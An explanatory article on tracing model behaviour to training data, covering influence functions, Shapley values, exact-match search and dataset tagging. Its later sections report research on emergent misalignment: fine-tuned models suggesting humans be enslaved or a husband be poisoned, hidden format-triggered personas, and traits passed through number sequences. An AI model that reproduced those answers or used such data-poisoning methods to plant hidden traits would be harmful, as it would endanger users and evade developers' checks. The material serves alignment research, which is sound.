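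If a developer uses the list to filter a dataset, a few wrong entries mean that some useful text is thrown away. Errors matter more if the list is used to decide who gets paid or blamed for what a model does, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn against relying on influence scores for this. Even a correct ranking would not be enough to divide royalties. TrackStar, for example, scales every gradient to the same length before comparing them, so a document with twice the score of another did not necessarily have twice the effect.

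## Why influence spreads over many examples and parameters

Even much better attribution methods might fail to find a document responsible for a model's answer. A developer with unlimited computing power could retrain the model without each document in turn and find that no single removal changed the answer. This can happen because training documents repeat one another and their effects on the weights do not simply add up.

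### How two documents share the credit

Suppose only two web pages in a model's training data say that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, and either one is enough for the model to learn the date. Leave-one-out retraining measures a page's influence by removing that page, retraining the model, and checking whether it still knows the date. The model still learns the date from the remaining page, so each page gets an influence of zero, although the model would not know the date if both were missing.

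Now suppose the model needs both pages. One says the tower opened for a certain world's fair, and the other gives the year of that fair. Removing either page lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each page has an influence of 1. The two influences add up to 2, twice the score they are supposed to explain.

The Shapley value avoids this mismatch. To calculate it, imagine adding the documents to the training data one at a time, record how much the score rises with each addition, and average over all possible orders:

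$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(\text{documents before } i, \text{ plus } i) - v(\text{documents before } i) \right]$$

Here n is the number of documents and v is the score of a model trained on the documents in the brackets. If either page is enough, the page that comes first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing. If the model needs both pages, the page that comes second raises the score by 1. In both cases, averaging over the two orders gives each page one half.

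An even split seems fair in both cases, but it doesn't show how many pages a developer would have to delete to remove the date from the model. The developer would have to delete both pages if either is enough, but only one if both are needed. An even split also gives each page little credit when there are many copies. If a thousand pages state the date and any one is enough, each gets a thousandth.

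### When effects multiply

Documents on unrelated subjects can interact too, because a network multiplies together numbers that different documents have changed. A simple example is a network whose output is a times b, where a and b are weights that both start at 1. Training on document A raises a to 3, and training on document B raises b to 3. Either document alone raises the output from 1 to 3, but both together raise it to 9.

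| Training data | a | b | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A only | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B only | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

Each document alone produces a gain of 2. Together they produce a gain of 8, so 4 of it belongs to neither document alone.

Starting from the finished model gives a different answer. Without A the output falls from 9 to 3, so A seems to account for 6 of the gain. B seems to account for another 6, which makes 12 in total, although the whole gain is only 8. An influence estimate based on gradients has the same problem. It exactly predicts the effect of removing either document alone, but adding the two estimates predicts an output of 9 − 12 = −3 without both, when the output would really be 1. The Shapley value gives each document 4, the average of 2 and 6. Splitting the extra gain equally is a convention, since nothing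 in the network corresponds to A's half.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should use attribution to choose their training data. But it warns that an estimate of the effect of removing one document does not show the effect of replacing a whole mixture of data.

A real network multiplies weights from dozens of layers, so far more documents can interact in this way. Ten billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and interactions can involve many more than two documents. One document can also change how much the model learns from another. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which language models learned more from sources whose claims fitted the rest of the training data than from sources that contradicted it. The effect of an article therefore depends partly on other articles that support or contradict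 the same source.

### Finding a fact that fifty documents state

Web text is very repetitive, so attribution methods need to handle facts that many documents state. To test how well they do this, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) created the Controlled Attribution Benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on made-up facts that it could not have learned in pretraining. In one task, each fact was that an invented function always returns a certain value. Each fact appeared in 1 to 50 documents, all worded differently.

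The researchers then asked the model for the value in a format that none of those documents used, and checked whether attribution methods ranked the documents that taught the fact at the top. If 50 documents taught a fact, a method's recall was the share of them that appeared in its top 50.

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35. When Yu and colleagues added documents that imitated the format of the questions but described an irrelevant function, TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero at every level of repetition. Increasing the number of different facts made less difference.

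Keyword search with BM25 did well throughout because every function had a unique name. Most facts on the web don't have one, so this result probably overstates how well keyword search would work there. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier built a benchmark of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles to make such word matching less effective.

Some of the low scores may be correct. If 49 other documents teach the same fact, removing one probably changes very little, so a score near zero would be accurate. Such scores still don't help someone find the documents that taught the fact. But Yu and colleagues also found a fault, which they call dilution, in how the methods calculate their scores.

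Most methods score a document by averaging over all its tokens, and only a few of those tokens state the fact. These few also get too little weight, because the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token:

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p) \, \nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

When the model predicts a token with 99 per cent confidence, this factor is 0.01, and the token contributes almost no gradient. A fact can therefore be harder to trace when the model has learned it well.

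To fix this, Yu and colleagues removed the factor by computing gradients with the loss on the right, the negative log-odds, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents mixed in, a simple method that compares gradients had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

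The new loss also helped on an older benchmark of real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model. Factual accuracy dropped by 8 per cent with TRAK's original scores and by 40 per cent with the new loss, so the documents ranked highest by the new loss mattered much more as a group. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark. The best number of tokens to keep varied between tasks, and a developer who doesn't already know the right documents has no obvious way to choose it. The benchmark is also limited to one-token answers, after fine-tuning on a single task.

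### Removing toxic text

A general tendency, such as using toxic language, may come from almost anywhere in the training data, whereas a made-up fact has a known set of sources. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-160M, a small research model, on a billion tokens of web text. They used EK-FAC to score each training example by its influence on toxic completions, then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model from scratch.

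Removing up to 10 per cent of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half of them reduced it by 33 per cent but damaged the model. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, rose by 21 per cent, and it became 13 per cent less accurate at predicting the last word of a passage.

Part of the problem was again that the method scored whole documents. Many high-scoring examples contained common tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the", that had nothing to do with toxicity. A document can also be harmless except for one sentence. Coalson and colleagues' method, IF-GUIDE, therefore scores each token by its influence on toxic completions minus its influence on harmless ones. It selects high-scoring tokens and the tokens next to them, giving priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens, until it has selected 2 per cent of the training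 text. The selected tokens stay in the data, but the training software reverses the sign of their loss, so training makes the model less likely to produce them.

Coalson and colleagues tested the result by generating 25 completions for each of thousands of prompts. At least one completion was toxic for 56 per cent of the prompts with ordinary training, compared with 5 per cent with IF-GUIDE. IF-GUIDE raised perplexity only from 25.8 to 26.8 for this model, but from 17.8 to 23.0 for a version of Llama with about a billion parameters.

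Penalising the selected tokens clearly helps reduce toxicity. The experiment is weaker evidence that those tokens caused the toxicity, because penalising a token does more than removing it. A model trained against toxic text learns to avoid it, which it would not learn from data that merely lacked such text. Coalson and colleagues found a direction in the activations of an IF-GUIDE model that seemed to suppress toxicity, since reversing it made the model much more toxic in its completions.

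A simpler filter, which used a toxicity classifier to flag documents and replaced them with clean text, lowered the figure from 56 to 30 per cent without influence scores. Matlin and colleagues note that Coalson and colleagues reused the same selected tokens when they trained larger models on the same text, so it is unclear whether what IF-GUIDE identified as toxic would also help to clean a new collection.

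### Deleting an artist from an image model

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) avoided estimating influence by designing a model from which they could delete training examples exactly. They studied diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Their diffusion ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained diffusion models at every step.

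Each training image goes to a different combination of these component models. With four components and two per image, there are six combinations, enough for six images. To delete an image that went to components 1 and 2, the researchers switch both off. Components 3 and 4 never trained on that image, and each of the other five images went to at least one of them. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. Most ensembles in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) had 22 components, which allow 705,432 combinations of eleven.

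The researchers delete an image, or everything by one artist, then run the ensemble again from the same random noise and compare the new picture with the original. For one picture from an ensemble trained on the work of 744 artists, they produced 744 alternatives, each leaving out the work of a different artist. They call the largest difference between the original and any alternative the counterfactual radius. If this radius is small, no single artist made much difference to the picture.

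Dai and Gifford measured this radius in 24 ensembles, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images. On average it shrank as the training set grew, roughly following an inverse power law, so every tenfold increase in data reduced the radius by about the same proportion. They call this shrinkage attribution decay. The curve fitted differences between pixels fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), and differences in what the pictures showed less closely, with an R² of 0.59. In a separate test with black-and-white images of digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed identical whichever training image the researchers deleted.

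Two of their examples show that visual similarity can mislead. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated an image that most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting that may be by Robert Campin. Without Campin's work, the ensemble generated a significantly different image. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated an image that most resembled a view of Castel Gandolfo by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Deleting all of Jones's work left that image largely unchanged.

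The radius might shrink with more data simply because each image becomes a smaller share of the training set, one in 100,000 instead of one in 256. To keep the deleted share constant, Dai and Gifford divided training sets of different sizes into 96 parts and deleted one part at a time. The radius still shrank with more data. It also shrank when they trained 1,280 ordinary diffusion models, each without one image, although those training sets contained at most 1,024 images.

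Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because many training images contain the features a model needs, so the remaining images make up for the loss of any one. If this is right, removing near-duplicates from the data should make outputs easier to attribute. Attribution decay would also be likely in other kinds of model, because the repetition is in the data. However, Dai and Gifford tested only images, and MIT's account of the study, *When AI art has no author* (2026), describes it as an open question whether large language models show the same decay.

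Common facts and ordinary phrasing are repeated often enough in text that other pages could make up for the loss of any one page containing them. A fact that only one page in the corpus states should be an exception, since no other page could replace it.

Dai and Gifford deleted one image, person or artist at a time, so their results do not rule out attributing a picture to a larger group, such as a school of painters. Some outputs can also be traced even when the training set is large. Dai and Gifford mention earlier research in which image models trained on about a billion pictures produced near-identical copies of training images, though only about once in a million attempts.

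### What a word-for-word match proves

Copied text is also the easiest language model output to trace to training data. Researchers can test whether a model has memorised a text by giving it the opening and checking whether it continues word for word. If a model reproduces several paragraphs of an obscure letter, the letter was almost certainly in its training data.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that finds matches between a model's replies and its training data. The tool works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches all 3.2 billion documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens.

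The search is fast because OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. A program can then look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a reply that occur in the training text, keeps those with the least common combinations of tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply.

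In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found several documents with the same words. In another, OLMo solved a competition problem that required calculating the number of ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool found the same calculation in the post-training data.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as causes of the reply or as evidence for it. OLMo might have written the same sentence about the Space Needle without any one of those pages, since other pages contain the same information. It might also have learned a general method for counting combinations from many other examples, and so not have needed that particular calculation.

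An exact search also misses text that the model has reworded or translated. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match into short fragments that many files shared. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but was ineffective, compared with a rival method, on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

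Even when a model has plainly copied a text, identifying the source depends on whether "source" means the text itself or a particular page that contains it. If a model recites a poem that appears on 500 websites, removing one of those websites from the training data would probably not affect the output, but removing the poem from all of them would. The poet would therefore have a good case that the model copied the poem, but no website owner could show that their own page made the difference.

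### Methods and scattered evidence

Models can also solve problems without copying the answers from anywhere. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare the documents that influenced factual answers with those that influenced answers to simple maths problems. They ranked 5 million passages from the pretraining data by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

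The top 500 passages contained the answers to 30 to 55 per cent of the factual questions, but to only 7.4 per cent of the maths questions for the smaller model and none for the larger one. Some of the passages that answered factual questions were in Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for the English wording would have missed them. Gaps in the data do not fully explain the low maths figures, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found passages that contained a step of the solution but ranked below the top 500.

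The passages that ranked highly for maths often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For a question about the slope of a line, for example, they included a JavaScript function that calculates slopes. Passages that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to slope questions with different numbers. Rankings for different factual questions were mostly unrelated.

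Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned general procedures from many documents and relied less on each document for maths than for facts. For the larger model, however, the highest-ranked passages had a greater share of the total influence on maths questions than on factual ones, so in this sense the influence on maths was less spread out. They suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times before memorising it. They also say the difference could be noise, because the top passage for the maths question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

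The study also covered only a sample of 5 million pretraining passages, so the researchers may have missed rare passages with a large influence on maths, although they think this unlikely. Dilution could also explain some of the pattern. A model that already assigns a very high probability to 7 − 4 = 3 gets almost no gradient from a text containing that equation, so EK-FAC might have ranked worked answers too low.

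Sometimes a model learns a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned language models on five tasks whose training examples only implied a hidden fact. The models could then state the fact without first writing out any reasoning, even in some cases where giving a model the examples in its prompt was not enough.

Suppose each of a hundred documents gives the distance from an unnamed city to a different well-known city. One distance places the unnamed city on a circle, a second usually narrows it down to two points, and a third shows which is right. A model trained on all hundred documents might name the city correctly, and removing any one document would make no difference. With only three, removing any one could leave the model with two possible locations. A document's influence would therefore depend on how many others there were, and a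 search for the city's name would find none of them.

### Models built to be traceable

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by planning for tracing before they train a model. The diffusion ensemble, for example, lets them delete any one document's influence exactly. Its images were about as good as those of single diffusion models by a standard measure, though blurrier when the training set was small.

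The same arrangement would take a lot of computation for a large language model. Thirty-seven components would be enough to give each of ten billion documents its own combination, but each document would have to go to at least 16 of them. If every component were as large as the original model, training would take about 16 times as much computation, and all 37 components would have to run for every token of a reply. Even then, a developer who deleted each document in turn might find that no single deletion made a difference.

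Tracing an answer to a whole dataset takes less computation than tracing it to individual examples. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each dataset a tag and train the model on two versions of every example, one ordinary and one with the tag at the end. When a special marker comes before the prompt, the model answers and then names a dataset. Developers can also put a dataset's tag in the prompt to make the model refuse questions related to that dataset, which worked almost every time in the researchers' tests.

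Mo and colleagues fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets. On average, the models named the correct dataset for about 96 per cent of new questions. A separate one-billion-parameter classifier, trained to identify a response's dataset, was right about 98 per cent of the time. DebugLM did better than the classifier on finer distinctions, such as which of 199 fictitious authors a question was about.

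The classifier's success shows that a method can name the right dataset without access to the model that wrote the response. DebugLM's tag is just another output the model has learned to produce. The test measured whether the tag matched the dataset a question came from, so a correct tag does not show that the model would have answered differently without that dataset.

DebugLM also requires training on every example twice, and it cannot trace a finished model that was trained without tags. Mo and colleagues leave open whether it would still work with millions of overlapping sources, which is closer to what developers of the largest models would need.

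## Behaviour that no training example displays

Keyword search, word-for-word matching and dataset tags all rely on a visible connection between a behaviour and the text that caused it, but training can also change a model in ways that have no such connection. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, to write bad computer code. Afterwards, its answer to one user was that AIs should enslave humans. Its answer to another, who was fed up with their husband, included the suggestion to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. All the training examples were about programming, so a search for poison or slavery would have found nothing.

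Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned in this sense if its answers are harmful or hostile to the people it is supposed to help.

### Insecure code and its controls

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers made the discovery by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. They collected 6,000 coding requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, and paired each with an answer that contained a security hole but didn't mention it. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia. When the researchers asked the model to rate the security of its code out of 100, it answered 15. It rated its own alignment at 40, and they began to try other questions.

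The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions, and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4o almost never did. Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still normal, and it could answer the same question kindly on one attempt and maliciously on the next.

The model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, which is evidence against the explanation that the new training had simply worn away its safety training. The code-trained models also gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests.

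*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other, the educational dataset, kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither made the models broadly misaligned, even though the educational dataset trained the model to produce exactly the same insecure code. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code implies bad intentions only when nobody has asked for it. If so, the cause of the misalignment is a relation between request and answer, and it can't be found by searching the answers alone.

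Dubiński and colleagues, who include members of the original team, later found some misalignment in the educational control when they repeated the test with GPT-4.1. It was close to zero on the standard questions but rose to 7.1 per cent when they wrapped the questions in wording like that of the training requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3 per cent.

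The same team found other ways to produce misalignment that standard tests miss, so a developer who ran only those tests would not know there was anything to trace. In one experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting version of GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

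### Other data and other models

This effect is not specific to computer code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write thousands of questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on any of the wrong sets, but not when fine-tuned on the correct ones. After training on wrong advice about cars, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

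Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they infer that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The misalignment was also easy to undo. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

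The size of the effect varies a great deal between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of extra ones. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on questions outside the subject of the training data. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size.

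The results at both extremes need some caution. The adapters did not reach part of the machinery in most of Qwen3.8-27B's layers, which may be why it hardly changed. Ministral became worse at ordinary tasks, so some of its apparent misalignment may be plain error. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run. Still, the eight models trained on the insecure code that started this research averaged 0.00 on the original study's eight questions. The code's effect showed up mainly in other tests, such as those for discrimination. A developer who tests a dataset on one model or with one set of questions could therefore judge it safe and miss effects that another model or set of questions would show.

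### A character learned in pretraining

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about cars can lead it to suggest bank robbery. The explanation with the most direct evidence is that the model learned in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning strengthens one of these. Training could raise the probability of each wrong answer separately, but strengthening a character who gives bad advice raises the probability of all of them together, which lowers the loss quickly. The model's answers about money and marriage change as well, because the same character gives bad advice on those subjects.

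Wang and colleagues looked for such characters among GPT-4o's activations. They used a tool that had split the activations into 2.1 million features, and picked out 1,000 candidates, mostly by how much more active each became after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then strengthened and weakened the candidates to see which affected the model's behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features with strong effects were related to sarcasm.

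This is good evidence, because the researchers changed the feature and observed the result. The toxic persona feature also separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was wrong, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests. But the feature does not explain all of the bad behaviour. Strengthening it made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate about facts, and no single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models.

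Other researchers have found directions in the activations, which they call persona vectors, for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Influence* that researchers can use such a vector to identify fine-tuning data that will give a model the trait.

If the persona explanation is right, part of the cause lies in the pretraining text, where the model learned how villains talk. A search of that text would find many villains. However, the original GPT-4o learned from the same text and behaved well, so finding them would not explain what changed.

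Training on harmless facts can also make a model take on a character. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset from another study by Betley and colleagues. It contains 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, and 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all request an unusual answer format. After training on this mixture, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a prompt requested that format. When one did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11 per cent of the standard questions.

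Many people like Wagner, so that example alone reveals little. The answers point to one person only when taken together, much as several distances can identify an unnamed city.

Models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century can reason as if they were living in it, even in conversations on other subjects. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) mention this result in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* as a parallel to emergent misalignment. Such a model might give an outdated answer about medicine even though no training example mentioned medicine.

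### The structure of the task

The persona explanation doesn't predict very well where misalignment will appear. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), fine-tuned a model on harmful responses for one combination at a time, and tested it on all twelve.

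Misalignment spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks. A model trained on harmful tutoring in medicine was more likely to be harmful when tutoring in finance than when critiquing something medical. Misalignment did spread strongly between advising and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. Some requests also leave little room for harm, such as summarising a passage of mathematics, which is hard to do maliciously while still making sense.

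Askin and colleagues then tested the idea in an artificial language, with a small model they trained from scratch. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the last item in a sequence or the first, and they labelled one of them "misaligned". They trained the model to prefer the misaligned answer in one domain and measured how often it gave the misaligned answer in other domains. The preference spread further for tasks the model had learned well. They suggest that a model may use the same computation in every domain for a task it knows well, so training that changes the computation in one domain also changes it in the others.

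An artificial language contains no malicious characters, which suggests that narrow training can have broad effects without one. A defender of the persona explanation could reply that the small model's pretraining data included both kinds of answer, and that the model may have learned a general tendency to give the second kind. The two explanations could also both be right, with a persona accounting for the harmful content of the answers and the structure of the tasks affecting where it appears. Domingues and colleagues consider the question unresolved because supporters of each explanation have used different data, models and training methods.

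Some of the spread may be predictable even without an explanation. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how strongly a model shows a trait in the training domain and in another domain. For a given pair of domains, the relation was about the same across model families and sizes when the researchers trained all the layers. But earlier training can change how far a trait spreads. In experiments for *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a first stage of training made the effects of a second stage less tied to the second stage's prompts, even when the two stages taught different behaviours. A behaviour may therefore spread because of a stage of training that had nothing to do with it.

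### Which bad advice matters most

Neither explanation identifies the examples that did the most to misalign a particular model. In September 2026, Paulo and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, tried to find them. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice from Wang and colleagues' data and asked it 44 questions, ten times each. Another model judged about 45 per cent of the answers misaligned.

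They then used EK-FAC to estimate how much each training example contributed. In the influence formula, they represented the behaviour as a contrast between misaligned and aligned answers to the same question, so that the scores would not just reflect what all the answers had in common, such as being in English. To test the scores, they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained. They did this twelve times for each condition, varying the random starting values and the order of the data. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a program that classifies text as harmful or safe.

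| Fifth of the examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Chosen at random | Barely changed |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The scores were informative across their whole range. Models trained on only the most influential tenth of the data were about 20 percentage points more misaligned than models trained on a random tenth, and those trained on the least influential tenth were about 20 points less misaligned.

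But removing the most influential fifth of the examples left most of the misalignment. Training on a random 5 per cent of the examples, about 300, misaligned the model slightly more than training on all 5,900. Many small groups were therefore enough to cause the behaviour, and no small group was necessary. Web pages that repeat a date pose the same problem, except that the examples here don't state the behaviour they cause.

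It is not obvious from reading the examples why some are more influential than others. In one of the most influential, a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer is told that courses are unnecessary and that six months of watching home renovation programmes will do. In one of the least influential, a software engineer with 14 years of experience asks for an advanced course in a project management method and is told to take a beginners' course. How blatant the error is does not fully explain the difference, because the least influential examples also include advice to visit as many coffee shops as possible in Amsterdam instead of technology events.

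Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the training examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. They write that they have no convincing hypothesis about which characteristic of the data is responsible.

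The answer may also depend on the model. The researchers computed influence scores for ten other models, from the Qwen and Llama families. For the career advice, some pairs of models gave negatively correlated rankings, whereas two runs of the same model gave rankings with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from another model usually helped to filter OLMo's data, but OLMo's own scores worked better.

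Paulo and colleagues identified training examples that caused the behaviour and confirmed this by retraining, but they could not explain why those examples had that effect. A developer could use the scores to clean this dataset for this model. But to write a rule for future data, or to warn the people who write training examples what to avoid, the developer would need to know what the influential examples have in common.

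### Attributing a trait instead of an answer

Part of the difficulty may be that ordinary influence functions start from particular answers. Kowal and colleagues give the example of a fine-tuned model that encouraged a user to take violent revenge, in an answer that also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. When they grouped the influential training data by feature, the top features concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, so the method had explained the answer's wording more than its encouragement of violence.

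Their method, Concept Influence, keeps the influence formula but replaces the behaviour f. In place of the probability of an answer, it uses the strength of a chosen direction v in the activations a at layer ℓ while the model processes a text x:

$$f(\theta) = v^{\top} a_{\ell}(x; \theta)$$

If v is a persona vector for "evil", the formula estimates how much each training example strengthened the model's activations in that direction. For the revenge answer, the top features were now about slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime.

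Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mistakes in school maths. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had a judge rate its answers for evil from 0 to 100. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure-code mixture produced an evil rating of about 1, but training on the top-scoring 10 to 20 per cent of it produced ratings around ten times as high.

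Concept Influence takes about as long as the ordinary method, scoring 1,000 examples in 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. Neither figure includes the work on the Hessian. A simpler method, called a vector filter, only measures how strongly the model's activations on each example point in the direction v, and it took 57 seconds. Kowal and colleagues show that the filter can be derived from Concept Influence by leaving out most of the terms. It sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which have no obvious connection with evil, so it is least dependable in the cases that are hardest to trace by reading the examples.

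The vector filter did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, 2 to 3 per cent of which were toxic. This raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they used only the 5 per cent of the data that the filter ranked as safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8.

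All these methods require someone to choose the direction first. A developer who suspects malice can use them to look for its sources, but can't use them to trace a trait that nobody has thought of.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is an extreme case of behaviour that the training text does not display. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything but numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student then named the teacher's animal as its favourite much more often than before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of a student's reply. Askin and colleagues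 note that misalignment can also pass through numbers, code and written reasoning.

Two of the early controls counted against the explanation that the numbers carried a hidden meaning. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models that had started training from different random weights, although a message that any model could decode should have reached those students too.

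*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a simpler version that does not involve language. A small network, the teacher, learns to recognise handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student network with the same starting weights trains only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to recognise digits even though its training includes no images of digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs.

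This is possible because both kinds of output depend on the same weights. Suppose the teacher and student each have a single weight, w, which starts at 1, and that the digit output is 3w and the extra output is 2w. Training on digits moves the teacher's w to 1.1, so its extra output rises from 2 to 2.2. Training the student to match 2.2 moves its w towards 1.1 too, which raises its digit output from 3 towards 3.3. A student with different random starting values might have an extra output of −2w. Training would then have to lower w to raise the extra output from −2 towards 2.2, so the digit output would fall.

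Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. Let J be the table of how much each copied output changes with each weight at the shared starting point, and let δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{student}} = \eta \, J^{\top} J \, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta^{\top} \Delta\theta_{\text{student}} = \eta \, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

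A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves in the direction opposite to the teacher's change. It moves partly in the same direction unless the trait did not change the copied outputs at all. If the teacher acquired the trait through one small step that lowered some loss, the student's step lowers that loss too. The calculation does not include the subject of the training text.

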